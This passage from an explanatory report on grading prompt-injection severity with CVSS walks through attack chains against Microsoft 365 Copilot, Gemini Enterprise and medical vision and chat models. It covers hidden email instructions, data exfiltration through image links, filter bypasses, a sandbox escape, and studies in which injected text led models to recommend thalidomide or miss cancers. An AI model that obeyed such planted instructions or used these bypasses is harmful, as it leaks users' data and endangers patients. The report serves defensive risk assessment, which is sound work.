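2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about something else. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the email. To improve the odds, the researchers filled the message with sections on subjects that employees often ask about.
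3. Copilot follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in front of it and puts that information into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but its filter missed one way of writing them.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically. The browser accepts images only from approved sites, so the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. That service then contacted the attacker's server and delivered the data.

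The stolen data could include the employee's conversation with Copilot and any document Copilot had retrieved. The email could also instruct Copilot not to cite it, leaving the employee little reason to suspect anything. The researchers first found versions that required the victim to click a link or accept an invitation to a site, and kept looking until they found one that required neither.

GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, records that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (critical) and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, scored it 7.5 (high). They agreed on everything relevant to the internal-user rule: the attack works across a network, with low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction. Neither lowered its score to reflect that only employees can use Copilot, and neither counted the employee's question as user interaction.

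Microsoft and the NVD disagreed about impact. Microsoft recorded a large loss of confidentiality and a small loss of integrity, and judged that the scope had changed. The NVD recorded only the loss of confidentiality, with scope unchanged. In CVSS, scope changes when a flaw in one component harms something under a different authority's access controls, and the formula then raises the score.

If a rater had mistakenly scored EchoLeak as requiring an ordinary login, Microsoft's score would have fallen from 9.3 to 8.5, and the NVD's from 7.5 to 6.5. (The reduction is smaller when scope changes, because the weight for an ordinary login is then 0.68.) Either mistake would have moved the flaw into a lower severity band, and a team that fixes problems in order of severity would have left it open for longer.

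The chain is rated low complexity even though it got past several defences, because FIRST instructs analysts to assume that the attacker already understands the target's default defences. The complexity rating therefore depends on whether the attack works reliably once the chain has been discovered, not on the effort of discovering it.

Aim found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Customers didn't need to do anything, according to *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a notice from the security company Field Effect. The flaw was made public on 11 June.

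No criminal is known to have used EchoLeak. Three days after publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) marked exploitation as "none", although it judged that attackers could automate the attack. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers, and *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study of the flaw, found no sign of attacks either. Victims would probably not have noticed an attack, but the stolen data would have passed through a Microsoft service, so Microsoft was better placed than its customers to look for traces.

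According to Ravia, however, customers could not have prevented the attack by changing administrator settings or employees' behaviour. Aim sells protective software for AI systems and had an interest in saying so, but the sequence of events supports the claim, since the flaw stayed open for about four months and only Microsoft could close it. An organisation that had rated Copilot as low-risk because it was internal would have been wrong throughout that time, and could not have discovered the mistake from its own logs.

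### Later attacks through outside content

The same team, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026 under the name ReLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, each begins with an outsider's email, which the employee doesn't need to open, and ends with confidential data on the attacker's server. One sends the data out through an image and Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Another makes Copilot create a document containing a malicious web address, which Microsoft's background systems then visit. In the third, Copilot runs code that escapes the network restrictions on its sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off.

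Microsoft scored the sandbox flaw 8.6, the formula's result for an attack that needs no account and no action by a victim, severely damages confidentiality and changes scope. Requiring an ordinary login would lower the score to 7.7. Cato knew of no affected customers.

According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, an Italian news report, the researchers warned Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed the flaws between 17 September and 15 November. At least one flaw therefore remained unfixed for around three months after Microsoft learned of it. The researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts, which suggests that finding such attacks now takes less human labour than it did for EchoLeak.

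Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, also had this weakness, a zero-click flaw that Noma Security found in June 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, an attacker could hide instructions in a shared document, a calendar event or an email, and an employee's routine search would then expose corporate data. Google responded by changing how the product works with its retrieval and indexing systems. Administrators who choose which sources the assistant may search are also deciding which outsiders can reach the model, because every user's query can draw on those sources.

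Unlike these attacks, one found in 2026 used the chat box. Varonis, a data-security company, discovered that when an employee clicked a link to Copilot's search page, text in the link could reach the model as an instruction. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) explains that the link pointed to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that look for suspicious sites were unlikely to flag it. The attack, known as SearchLeak, could extract emails, security codes and files, according to Varonis's account on the Cloud Security Alliance's website. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team, mentions no reports of active exploitation.

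SearchLeak shows that a chat box behind a login can still receive an outsider's words. Before listing "every signed-in employee" as the widest group who can write to the box, a rater should check whether a link can fill it in. Microsoft scored SearchLeak 6.5 and the NVD scored it 7.5. For a severe loss of confidentiality, the formula gives 6.5 if the victim has to act and 7.5 if not, so the two may well have disagreed about whether the click counted as user interaction. Microsoft also labelled the flaw critical in its own severity rating, although 6.5 is medium on the CVSS scale.

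Researchers demonstrated all of these attacks, and none of the reports names a victim. But criminals do send injected instructions by email. On 7 October 2026, the email-security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign whose messages contained hidden instructions for AI assistants as well as a lure for the human reader. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that the hidden text could make an assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was or how often it succeeded.

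The sample message also looked internal because its sender and recipient addresses were the same, as if the employee had written to themselves. An apparently internal address is therefore very weak evidence that a colleague sent the message. Letting the assistant read only messages from colleagues would help lower the grade of a firm's email row if the mail system verified where each message came from.

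### How a framework for financial firms treats insiders

When a channel really is closed to outsiders, how much the rating drops depends on how far the firm can trust the people inside. The AI adoption framework from FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, an industry group whose members include Citi, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, is a good place to look for a lower internal rating. Its working group limited the first draft to internal uses of ready-made AI tools, as CIO Dive reported. If internal use made prompt injection a minor problem, the group could have said so in that draft.

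The early text of FINOS's *Prompt injection* entry lists "users of the application" and malicious internal agents as possible attackers. It describes prompt injection as one of the most popular attacks because it requires the fewest privileges. It presents indirect injection mainly as a way to hijack another user's session, a natural concern when everyone involved works for the same firm.

Version 3 of FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (26 October 2026) covers prompt injection under RI-10. The entry adds outside attackers to the insiders it already covered, and now lists "external users and malicious internal actors". Indirect injection comes from third-party sources such as websites, emails and documents. For example, another company's market report or a customer feedback form could distort a loan decision or a summary for an analyst.

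Neither version lowers the risk for an internal tool. RI-10 notes that prompt injection typically needs no special privileges. That description fits both an outsider without a login, which scores 7.5, and an employee with an ordinary login, which scores 6.5, so it doesn't settle which CVSS value to use. It does rule out the idea that an attacker must first gain unusual authority within the firm.

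Restricting a tool to employees does not reduce the harm done when it gives them wrong answers. If an internal tool misstates a policy, employees act on the answer, and FINOS warns elsewhere in the framework that the resulting errors can spread across the organisation. An internal tool can also mislead the people who make decisions about all customers, whereas a public chatbot misleads one customer at a time.

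### Malicious insiders, stolen accounts and contractors

Logs deter attackers most in the chat box, where the attacker's name appears beside the request. They deter less when an employee attacks a colleague indirectly. Suppose a clerk saves a file with hidden instructions to the shared drive, and a finance manager's assistant retrieves it and sends out confidential figures. The log records the manager's account reading the figures and sending the message. Investigators can find the clerk only if the system also records which documents the assistant retrieved and who last edited them. FINOS lists missing audit logs among the weaknesses of the indexes that assistants search, so a rater shouldn't assume these records exist.

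The log doesn't deter a thief with a stolen account, because it records somebody else's name. The thief can also open the victim's files directly, so tricking the assistant into opening them adds little beyond speed. The greater danger is that the thief can use the account to write to places where colleagues' assistants will read. Playtech's *Prompt injection în companie*, a Romanian article for a general audience, notes that a compromised account can alter an internal page that an AI agent uses later. Only four people can edit the manufacturer's staff handbook, but a thief who gets one of their passwords can reach every employee who asks the assistant about policy.

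An attacker can also use the two kinds of injection in sequence. Opening the attachment in Barracuda's sample would have led to malware or the theft of the employee's credentials. An attacker could therefore use indirect injection to take over an account, then use that account to reach channels restricted to insiders. Restricting a channel to insiders justifies a lower rating only if their accounts are secure.

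How often internal accounts are stolen, or their owners turn against the firm, matters more in a large firm than a small one. Let *q* be the probability that either happens to a given account during a year. If the accounts are independent, the formula for repeated attack attempts also applies to them, and the table below gives the chance that at least one is affected. The values of *q* are illustrative.

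| Probability for one account in a year | Firm with 50 accounts | Firm with 2,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 86% |

CVSS lowers the rating by one point for both firms, but a firm with 50 accounts can reasonably hope that nobody hostile will use its assistant this year, while one with 2,000 should be much less confident. Treating accounts as independent probably makes the larger percentages too high, because a single phishing campaign can capture many accounts at once, while few or none are captured in other years.

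*q* is hard to estimate. RI-10 gives no figure for how often insiders attack, and the cases described above all involve outsiders. That is poor evidence that insiders are harmless, because security companies look for attacks that need no account, which are the most alarming, and an employer that catches a dishonest clerk has little reason to publish the details. Broad statistics on insider incidents would help only a little, since they count many kinds of theft that don't involve an assistant. The firm's own records of stolen passwords and disciplinary cases are a better starting point, if it detects most such thefts and misconduct.

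Contractors also weaken the case for a lower rating. They sign in as employees do, so their access counts the same under CVSS, but they may leave within weeks and may work for a competitor at the same time. They are also less likely to be entitled to everything on the shared drive, so the argument that an attacker gains nothing new is weakest for them. A firm that calls its assistant internal should count every account that can open it, including those of temporary staff, suppliers with guest access and people who have left but whose accounts still work.

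### Assistants that can read more than the person asking

The entitlement argument fails if the assistant has broader access than its users. An employee who uses an over-privileged service account to get a colleague's salary from the payroll has gained information they weren't entitled to see, so the rater can't set the impact to zero.

Under the formula, requiring an ordinary login lowers the score for a severe loss of confidentiality by one point, to 6.5, if scope is unchanged. But a payroll system that other programs also use normally has its own access controls, and getting past them through an assistant with excessive permissions counts as a change of scope. This raises the score to 7.7, which more than offsets the reduction for the login and is slightly higher than the 7.5 for a stranger who corrupts the answers of a public chatbot.

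An honest question may be enough to cause this failure. FINOS warns that missing or overly permissive access controls on a document index can let people retrieve material they aren't authorised to see. The shared authorisation that *LLM Prompt Injection* recommends fixes this. A firm should confirm that its assistant works this way before lowering the rating on the grounds that users are entitled to the data, and it should test with an account that has very little access, such as a new contractor's.

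### Applying the discount to the manufacturer's assistant

A reasonable rule is to lower a channel's grade by at most one step, and only if outsiders can't write to that channel, either directly or through text that employees copy into it. One step is roughly equivalent to the one point that CVSS allows. The firm should also require personal accounts, with no shared passwords, and logs that somebody reads.

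The manufacturer's chat box has a low grade because the harm usually stays within the attacker's own session. If that judgement already relies on employees being entitled to the data, the rater shouldn't lower the grade again for the same reason. The handbook can keep its low grade as long as the four editors protect their accounts and no page includes text copied from outside. The shared drive gets no reduction, because suppliers' brochures end up there, and the email row gets none either.

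If the manufacturer opened the assistant's chat box to its customers, the grade for the chat row would rise sharply, because customers have no right to see the firm's files. The email row would stay at high, as it was when only employees could sign in. Since the worst row sets the overall grade, the assistant would be rated high both before and after the change.

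## How medicine, finance and other critical domains raise the rating

Suppose a hospital pharmacy runs an assistant that answers nurses' questions about doses. It searches one reference text and has no tools, so it can't open a patient's record or order a drug. If an attacker alters a page of the reference text, the assistant may state ten times the correct dose, and a nurse who trusts it may give the patient that amount. The attack can harm the patient even though the attacker steals nothing and the assistant only answers a question.

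The nurse takes the action that the assistant couldn't. The same attack on the library's chatbot would only send a visitor to a locked door. A critical domain can therefore justify a high rating even for a system with very little reach.

The domain matters most for indirect injection, because the person who reads the false answer doesn't know anyone has tampered with it. A nurse who tricks the assistant into telling her a wrong dose, by contrast, knows it is wrong. Direct injection becomes dangerous here when somebody else relies on the result, for example if a patient manipulates a chatbot into recommending an opioid and a busy doctor approves it.

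Someone can also lose their job over a leaked diagnosis, and an assistant that stops responding can delay treatment. CVSS adjusts separately for wrong, leaked and withheld answers, but wrong answers deserve most of the attention because every assistant gives answers, even one with no secrets to leak.

### Five questions about a bad answer

The word "medical" on a product says little about how much harm a bad answer would do. Five questions give a better idea.

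| Question | Suggests a lower grade | Suggests a higher grade |
|---|---|---|
| What is the worst credible harm? | A wasted journey | Death, serious injury or financial ruin |
| Can anyone reverse it? | A clerk can correct a booking | A patient has already taken the drug |
| Can the reader check the answer? | A pharmacist compares it with the label | A patient has no other source |
| How many people receive it? | One person, once | Every ward that follows the same protocol |
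| How quickly do they act on it? | A committee discusses it next month | A surgeon acts on it within seconds |

The word "credible" is needed because almost any error could lead to a death through an unlikely chain of events. A wrong opening hour from a library's chatbot could make a visitor miss a bus and then a hospital appointment, but analysts should not rate the chatbot on that basis. FIRST tells analysts to limit the impact to a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve.

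The first question sets a provisional level, and the others can move it. A serious harm becomes catastrophic if the same false answer reaches hundreds of people before anyone notices. A severe harm should be rated lower if a competent reader will check the answer before acting on it. The lower rating applies only if readers actually check when they are busy, since almost any answer can be checked in principle.

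The check also has to use an independent source. If the pharmacy's assistant cites the altered page, a careful nurse who follows the citation will find the same false dose. The label on the packet would be a better check, because the attacker would have to tamper with that too.

The questions apply equally well outside medicine and finance. An electricity company's assistant that tells engineers whether a cable is live scores badly on all of them unless the engineers test the cable first, as their safety procedure presumably requires. If they always do, the company can reasonably lower the severity rating, but it should raise the rating again if engineers start trusting the assistant and skip the test.

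### What a critical domain is worth in CVSS

CVSS represents the importance of accurate information with a setting called the integrity requirement. FIRST defines three levels by how a loss of integrity would likely affect the organisation or people associated with it, such as employees and customers. The requirement is low (weight 0.5) if the effect would be limited, medium (1) if it would be serious and high (1.5) if it would be catastrophic.

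Like a login that the buyer adds, the requirement belongs in the environmental score. Confidentiality and availability have requirements with the same weights. Where scope is unchanged, the environmental version of the impact equation is:

Impact = 6.42 × min[1 − (1 − CR × C) × (1 − IR × I) × (1 − AR × A), 0.915]

CR, IR and AR are the three requirements, and "min" caps the expression at 0.915. The attack scored in the previous section severely corrupts other people's answers and does nothing else, so C and A are zero and I is 0.56. The equation then reduces to 6.42 × IR × 0.56.

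The ease of the attack doesn't depend on the domain. Exploitability is still 3.887 for a public system and 2.835 behind an ordinary login. Adding it to the impact and rounding up gives these scores:

| Integrity requirement | Impact | Public system | Behind a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.5) | 1.798 | 5.685, so **5.7** (medium) | 4.633, so **4.7** (medium) |
| Medium (1) | 3.595 | 7.482, so **7.5** (high) | 6.430, so **6.5** (medium) |
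| High (1.5) | 5.393 | 9.280, so **9.3** (critical) | 8.228, so **8.3** (high) |

An internal system in a critical domain scores 8.3, higher than the 7.5 for a public system of ordinary importance, because moving from a medium to a high requirement adds 1.8 points and requiring a login subtracts only about one. But both scores are in the high band, so a team that sorts its work by band alone would treat the two systems alike.

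The 0.8-point gap, like the one-point discount for a login, is not a measurement. Mell, Spring and colleagues note in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* that people have questioned the design of the underlying base equation, because some of its features are unintuitive and the specification doesn't justify them. Rating the hospital system higher than the shop's is still plausible, because someone inside a hospital who can corrupt dosing advice is a bigger problem than a stranger who can corrupt a shop's delivery times.

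Leaving the requirement undefined has the same effect as setting it to medium, so a hospital that uses a general office assistant to draft discharge instructions has to raise the requirement itself.

### When the requirement adds less

The requirement multiplies the damage an attack does, so it raises the score less when the damage is small. If the attacker can alter only a limited part of the answers and has little control over the result, I falls to 0.22. The public system then scores 5.3 with a medium requirement and 6.1 with a high one, a difference of 0.8 instead of 1.8. A medical chatbot with this flaw would rank below an ordinary chatbot whose answers the attacker fully controls.

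A high integrity requirement also adds less when an attack is already severe in other ways. An attack on a public system that both steals all its data and fully corrupts its answers scores 9.1 with medium requirements and 9.8 with a high integrity requirement. If the attack also takes the system offline, it scores 9.8 either way, because the impact value is already almost at its 0.915 limit. In CVSS, the domain therefore makes the most difference to systems that can only give answers.

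A rater can easily count the domain twice. Integrity impact can be high even if the attacker alters only some of the data, provided the change has a direct and serious consequence for the affected component. A rater might rate the impact as high because the subject is medical, then choose a high requirement for the same reason. It is safer to base the impact on how far the attacker controls the answers, and to account for the consequences for patients or customers only in the requirement.

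CVSS also has limited ways to represent harm to people. FIRST lists threats to life among the factors an organisation may need to consider outside CVSS, although the requirement allows for catastrophic effects on individuals. The weight is capped at 1.5, whether an error endangers one patient or a thousand. SecurityWeek reports that healthcare security specialists had long complained of misleading scores before version 3.1, which introduced a standard way for industries to add their own measures.

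### MITRE's questions for hospitals

MITRE's *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (2019), from a US non-profit research organisation, turns the integrity requirement into a series of questions. MITRE wrote it for version 3.0 of CVSS and for devices, but a hospital could put the same questions to a chatbot. The analyst considers whether a loss of integrity is likely to have a catastrophic impact through any of the following:

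- delayed therapy
- wrong therapy
- deleted or modified health records
- damage to reputation
- financial loss
- disruption to operations or workflow

A single "yes" or "unknown" makes the requirement high. If every answer is "no", the analyst asks whether a serious effect is likely. The requirement is medium if the answer is "yes" or "unknown" and low if it is "no".

Uncertainty can therefore raise the grade, but MITRE doesn't let it lower one. An analyst who doesn't know whether a firewall or private network limits access can't lower the grade on that basis. The same principle suits prompt injection, where a rater often doesn't know who can edit a document or whether anyone reads the logs.

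The drawback is that a hospital may end up with a high requirement for nearly everything, because it is hard to rule out a catastrophic blow to its reputation. If every system gets the same grade, the grade can't help anyone decide what to fix first. MITRE's working group acknowledged that a rubric covering only safety might give financial and reputational harm a medium or low requirement. A rater who uses the full list should record which question produced the "high", so that readers can tell a threat to patients from a threat to the hospital's reputation.

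### Injection in medical advice

The best direct evidence that injection can produce dangerous medical answers comes from *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025). The researchers ran 216 simulated conversations between a patient and a model, half with an injection and half without. They tested each of 12 clinical scenarios three times per condition on each of three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

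Each conversation had six turns. A program added the injection to the patient's message in the third turn, and an attack succeeded if the model made an unsafe recommendation in the fourth. Some injections were adapted to the patient's circumstances to make an unsuitable remedy seem reasonable. Others used invented research or guidelines to support a drug the patient should never take.

The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4 per cent), including all of those with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini and 30 of 36 with Claude 3 Haiku. Without an injection, the models gave the unsafe recommendation in only four of 108 conversations. The bad advice was still present at the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, after the patient had asked about safety. Asking the model whether its advice is safe is therefore a poor check for patients.

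Five clinicians had sorted the scenarios by harm, taking into account the clinical consequences, whether they were reversible and whether regulators warn against the treatment. The moderate group included red ginseng for high blood pressure, which could delay proper care. The most dangerous group included thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. Attacks succeeded in all 27 moderate conversations and in more than 90 per cent at each of the two higher levels. (Lee and colleagues report 42 of 45 for high harm and 33 of 36 for extremely high harm, but their list of scenarios implies that the two labels should be the other way round.)

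Safety training protected patients better as the stakes rose, but only in some cases. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts, while the other two models recommended it in all six of theirs.

Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on larger models in October 2025, with five runs each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four. None of them recommended it without the injection. The larger models are clearly vulnerable to this attack, but the exact rate is uncertain, because five successes in five runs are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as low as about 48 per cent.

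These rates are far higher than the few per cent that Dziemian and colleagues found for agents, but the tests differ too much to show that medical questions are easier to attack. Lee and colleagues placed the injection inside the patient's own message, which models give more authority than a document, and mostly tested older and smaller models. They also didn't run comparable attacks on harmless subjects, so the effect of the domain can't be separated from the strength of the attack.

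The attack path also limits what we can learn from the study about likelihood. In the test on larger models, code in the patient's browser altered the message before the model received it, as a malicious extension might. Someone with that much control over a browser could probably alter the reply on the screen too, without deceiving the model. A hospital should use the result as evidence about impact, since it shows that a successful injection can produce specific, dangerous advice, and should estimate likelihood from the channels into its own system.

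### Injection in scans and surgical video

Medical images are another channel for prompt injection, and many reach a hospital from outside. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2025) describes how an external radiologist's scans can arrive on a disc or through servers with varying protection. The researchers tested 594 attacks on four models that interpret both images and text.

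The images came from 18 patients with confirmed cancers and were of six types, including CT scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. The injected instruction was to overlook the cancer. It appeared in the accompanying text, in the image or in the one before it, sometimes in tiny or faint lettering that a person could easily miss. The table gives the share of cancers that each model failed to report.

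| Model | Missed without injection | Missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The first column also matters because a model that misses between a sixth and two-fifths of obvious cancers without any attacker is too inaccurate for hospitals to rely on for diagnosis. Doctors who know about these errors will check the output, which reduces the harm an attacker can do. An attack on a more accurate model could do more harm if doctors stop checking its output.

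Hiding the text weakened some attacks. With faint lettering, Claude 3 Opus missed 14 per cent of the cancers instead of 69 per cent, whereas GPT-4o and Reka Core remained about as vulnerable. Clusmann and colleagues also tried to defend the models with an instruction to behave ethically, a second model as supervisor, and the two together. Only the ethical instruction helped significantly, and only on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it cut the rate of successful attacks from 64.8 to 27.8 per cent, which would still be alarming in a cancer clinic.

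All these models date from 2024. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on surgical video, tested somewhat newer ones in February 2026. The models analysed 100 short clips to detect bleeding, find a sponge left in the abdomen or perform one of six other tasks. The attacks added false information to the question or displayed it in a corner of the video, styled as a machine's status message.

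| Model | Correct without injection | False text in the question | False text throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

A false message in the first frame alone reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80 to 71 per cent. The attacks could also create false alarms. On clips with no bleeding, a message reporting bleeding cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70 to 3 per cent. A surgeon might quickly dismiss a false alarm after looking at the screen, but after repeated false alarms the team could start to ignore real ones.

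Much of the injected text consisted of false statements without commands. A filter that looks for commands may let such statements through, and a model that relies on them doesn't obviously violate any instructions. In a critical domain, a rater should therefore count channels that can carry false information as well as instructions.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that having people watch the video display is not enough of a safeguard, because false text can resemble a routine equipment reading. Text disguised as equipment information cut GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy on bleeding from 80 to 50 per cent, the same fall as with the more conspicuous message. The experiment tested models, not surgeons, so whether a surgical team would notice the false text is still open. A surgeon looking at a bleeding vessel has a good independent check on the model's answer, which a patient at home with a chatbot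 lacks.

As in the browser attack, the attacker needs considerable access. Zhang and colleagues suggest that someone could interfere with the connection between the camera equipment and the model, but acknowledge that there is little evidence of how common such attacks are. The newest model they tested dates from June 2025. Developers report much better resistance from their 2026 models, but those figures come from browsing, coding and office tasks and may not apply to hospital scans.

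### Finance

A manipulated financial answer can ruin someone even if the attacker never gets into their account. Hidden text in a company report might lead an investment adviser's AI assistant to describe a failing company as a safe choice for a client's pension. The client buys the shares, and the attacker, who already owned some, sells. A bank can often stop or refund a mistaken payment, but nobody will reverse this sale just because the advice was bad.

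In finance, the attacker also has a clear motive, because a false answer can be turned directly into money. CVSS does not score motive. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), explains that a risk analysis has to add outside factors such as threat. Finance may therefore deserve more attention than its CVSS score implies.

FINRA's *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals*, an undated guide from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, says prompt injection poses serious risks to firms of all sizes. Small firms depend on their suppliers' security controls. Midsize firms connect AI to sensitive data across several departments, so an attack could expose custom ers' data or proprietary strategies, or compromise compliance monitoring. In large firms, AI connected to customer databases and trading systems could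 give an attacker access to far more data.

Most of these concerns are about reach. FINRA stresses that an attacker doesn't have to break in, because the manipulated system already has legitimate access to the firm's data. Compliance monitoring is the exception, since a wrong answer is enough to compromise it. FINRA gives summarising a customer's complaint as one example of an ordinary request. If a dishonest broker adds hidden text to a complaint, or persuades the customer to include it, the summary may leave out the accusation, and the compliance officer will then have no reason to read the complaint itself.

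*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a better argument for treating finance as a special domain. The team, mostly from Bloomberg, points out that what counts as unsafe depends on the firm's duties. US investment advisers must serve their clients' best interests, and brokers' communications must be fair and balanced. An answer can break these rules and still pass a filter designed to catch insults or instructions for making weapons. Existing open-source filters missed most of the risks in the team's financial test data.

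General-purpose filters and disclaimers should therefore lower a financial assistant's severity rating only slightly. Gehrmann and colleagues note that one general benchmark accepts specialised advice as long as it comes with a disclaimer, but that this may not satisfy the rules for a firm whose business is giving advice. A disclaimer also doesn't help the reader spot a false recommendation.

They also warn that if many firms rely on generative AI for analysis, a bias in the model could shape investment strategies across the market. A report containing an injected prompt could have a similar effect if many firms' assistants read it on the same morning. Each firm would see only its own slightly odd recommendation, not the combined effect across firms.

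Neither FINRA's guide nor the Bloomberg study measures how often an injection succeeds against a financial assistant. There is therefore less evidence for finance than for medicine, and the case for a higher grade rests on the consequences of a wrong answer. The five questions can still lead to different grades for different financial systems. A system that gives retail pension advice deserves a high integrity requirement because clients can rarely check the advice and may lose their savings. A tool that drafts notes for analysts, who compare every figure with the published accounts, probably deserves a medium one. If both systems are internal, the attack that corrupts answers scores 8.3 for the pension system and 6.5 for the drafting tool.

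### The canteen and the dosage question

An organisation's domain is a poor guide to the domain of a particular answer. A hospital canteen's chatbot is not clinical, and its answers about opening times need only a low integrity requirement. But somebody will ask it whether the soup contains nuts, and a false answer could kill a person with a severe allergy, who may act on it within minutes and can't check the recipe.

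A single rating for the canteen bot would be wrong for one of its jobs, because the public score for the answer-corrupting attack is 5.7 for menu questions and 9.3 for allergy questions. Rating by use case gives each job its own row, just as each source of text has its own row in the channel table, and shows the hospital where to spend money. The hospital could have ordinary program code display the kitchen's allergen list beside every answer about food. Instructing the bot not to discuss allergies wouldn't be enough, since an injection may override that instruction.

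The manufacturer didn't build its general assistant to give medical advice, but an employee with a headache may ask it how many tablets to take. Lee and colleagues tested general-purpose models, so their results apply at least as well to this employee as to a patient using a specialised medical product.

A general assistant should not be rated as medical just because someone might ask it about a dosage. Otherwise every general assistant would receive the highest grade, and the grade would no longer distinguish between them. The rater should ask whether the use is foreseeable, whether people rely on the answer, and whether the model is likely to be reading an attacker's text when it answers. Suppose a sales manager asks the assistant that reads her email how many tablets to take. A stranger who emails her doesn't know she will ask this, and the dose is printed on the packet. The manufacturer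 can keep the ordinary requirement for this case.

The manufacturer's staff handbook might be different if it explains what to do after a chemical splash in the eyes. Employees would act on the assistant's answer at once, and a wrong answer could blind someone. The handbook's rating should therefore rise from low to medium, even though nothing about it is labelled "medical". That one-step rise is about what CVSS adds when the requirement goes from medium to high. The rating doesn't rise further, because only four editors can write to the handbook.

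A third possibility is to rate each query as it arrives. A program could recognise a dosage question and send it to a stricter process, perhaps one that quotes an approved text or calls a pharmacist. This is useful as a control, but it has several weaknesses as a way to rate a system:

- The organisation needs an exposure rating before launch, when there are no queries.
- If a model does the sorting, an injection may manipulate the sorter too.
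- A harmless question can lead to a dangerous answer. A nurse who asks for a summary of the overnight notes hasn't mentioned a dose, but the summary may contain one.

| Unit of rating | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| System | Gives one grade that is easy to report | Hides a dangerous use inside an ordinary product |
| Use case | Matches the grade to the harm and to the fix | Misses uses that nobody listed |
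| Query | Directs extra protection to risky questions | Comes too late for a design rating, and an attacker may fool it |

Rating by use case is the best default. FIRST describes the CVSS requirements in similar terms, since they reflect the business function that a system supports. Queries can then reveal use cases that the designers missed. If the manufacturer samples its logs and finds that employees regularly ask about medicines, it should add that use case to the list.

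### The EU AI Act's high-risk list

The European Union's AI Act (2024) also sorts AI by use, but its "high-risk" class is not a ready-made severity grade. AI in health and finance can fall into this class in two ways. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or part of one, if the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale, as it does for many medical devices. The second is a list of sensitive uses in Annex III.

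| Area | On the high-risk list | Not on it |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services; sorting emergency calls; triage of emergency patients | Booking appointments; general health information from a system that isn't a medical device |
| Finance | Assessing a person's creditworthiness; risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance | Detecting financial fraud; investment advice; trading |

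These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The class depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to do. A general assistant doesn't become high-risk because an employee asks it about medication, even if the answer is dangerous. The act also makes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but never for systems that profile people.

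Some omissions that make sense in a law about rights and safety would be serious mistakes in a security rating. The law's list of high-risk systems leaves out bank fraud detectors and assistants that recommend shares for a pension, yet an attacker who manipulates a fraud detector can get stolen money past it. Conversely, a credit-scoring system may be high-risk because it could discriminate against applicants, which can happen without an attacker. If it reads only numbers from the bank's own database, an outsider may have no way to inject text into it.

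The class also stays the same when the exposure changes. A triage system that reads only what nurses type is in the same class as one that reads patients' emails, though the second is much easier to attack. The act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use or outputs, so an organisation can use the class to work out its future legal duties. To grade severity, it still has to examine who can write to the system and what people do with its answers. The delay does not affect that grade, because a patient sent home by a manipulated triage system is in as much danger in 2026 as in 2028.

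## How the system's data and tools change the rating

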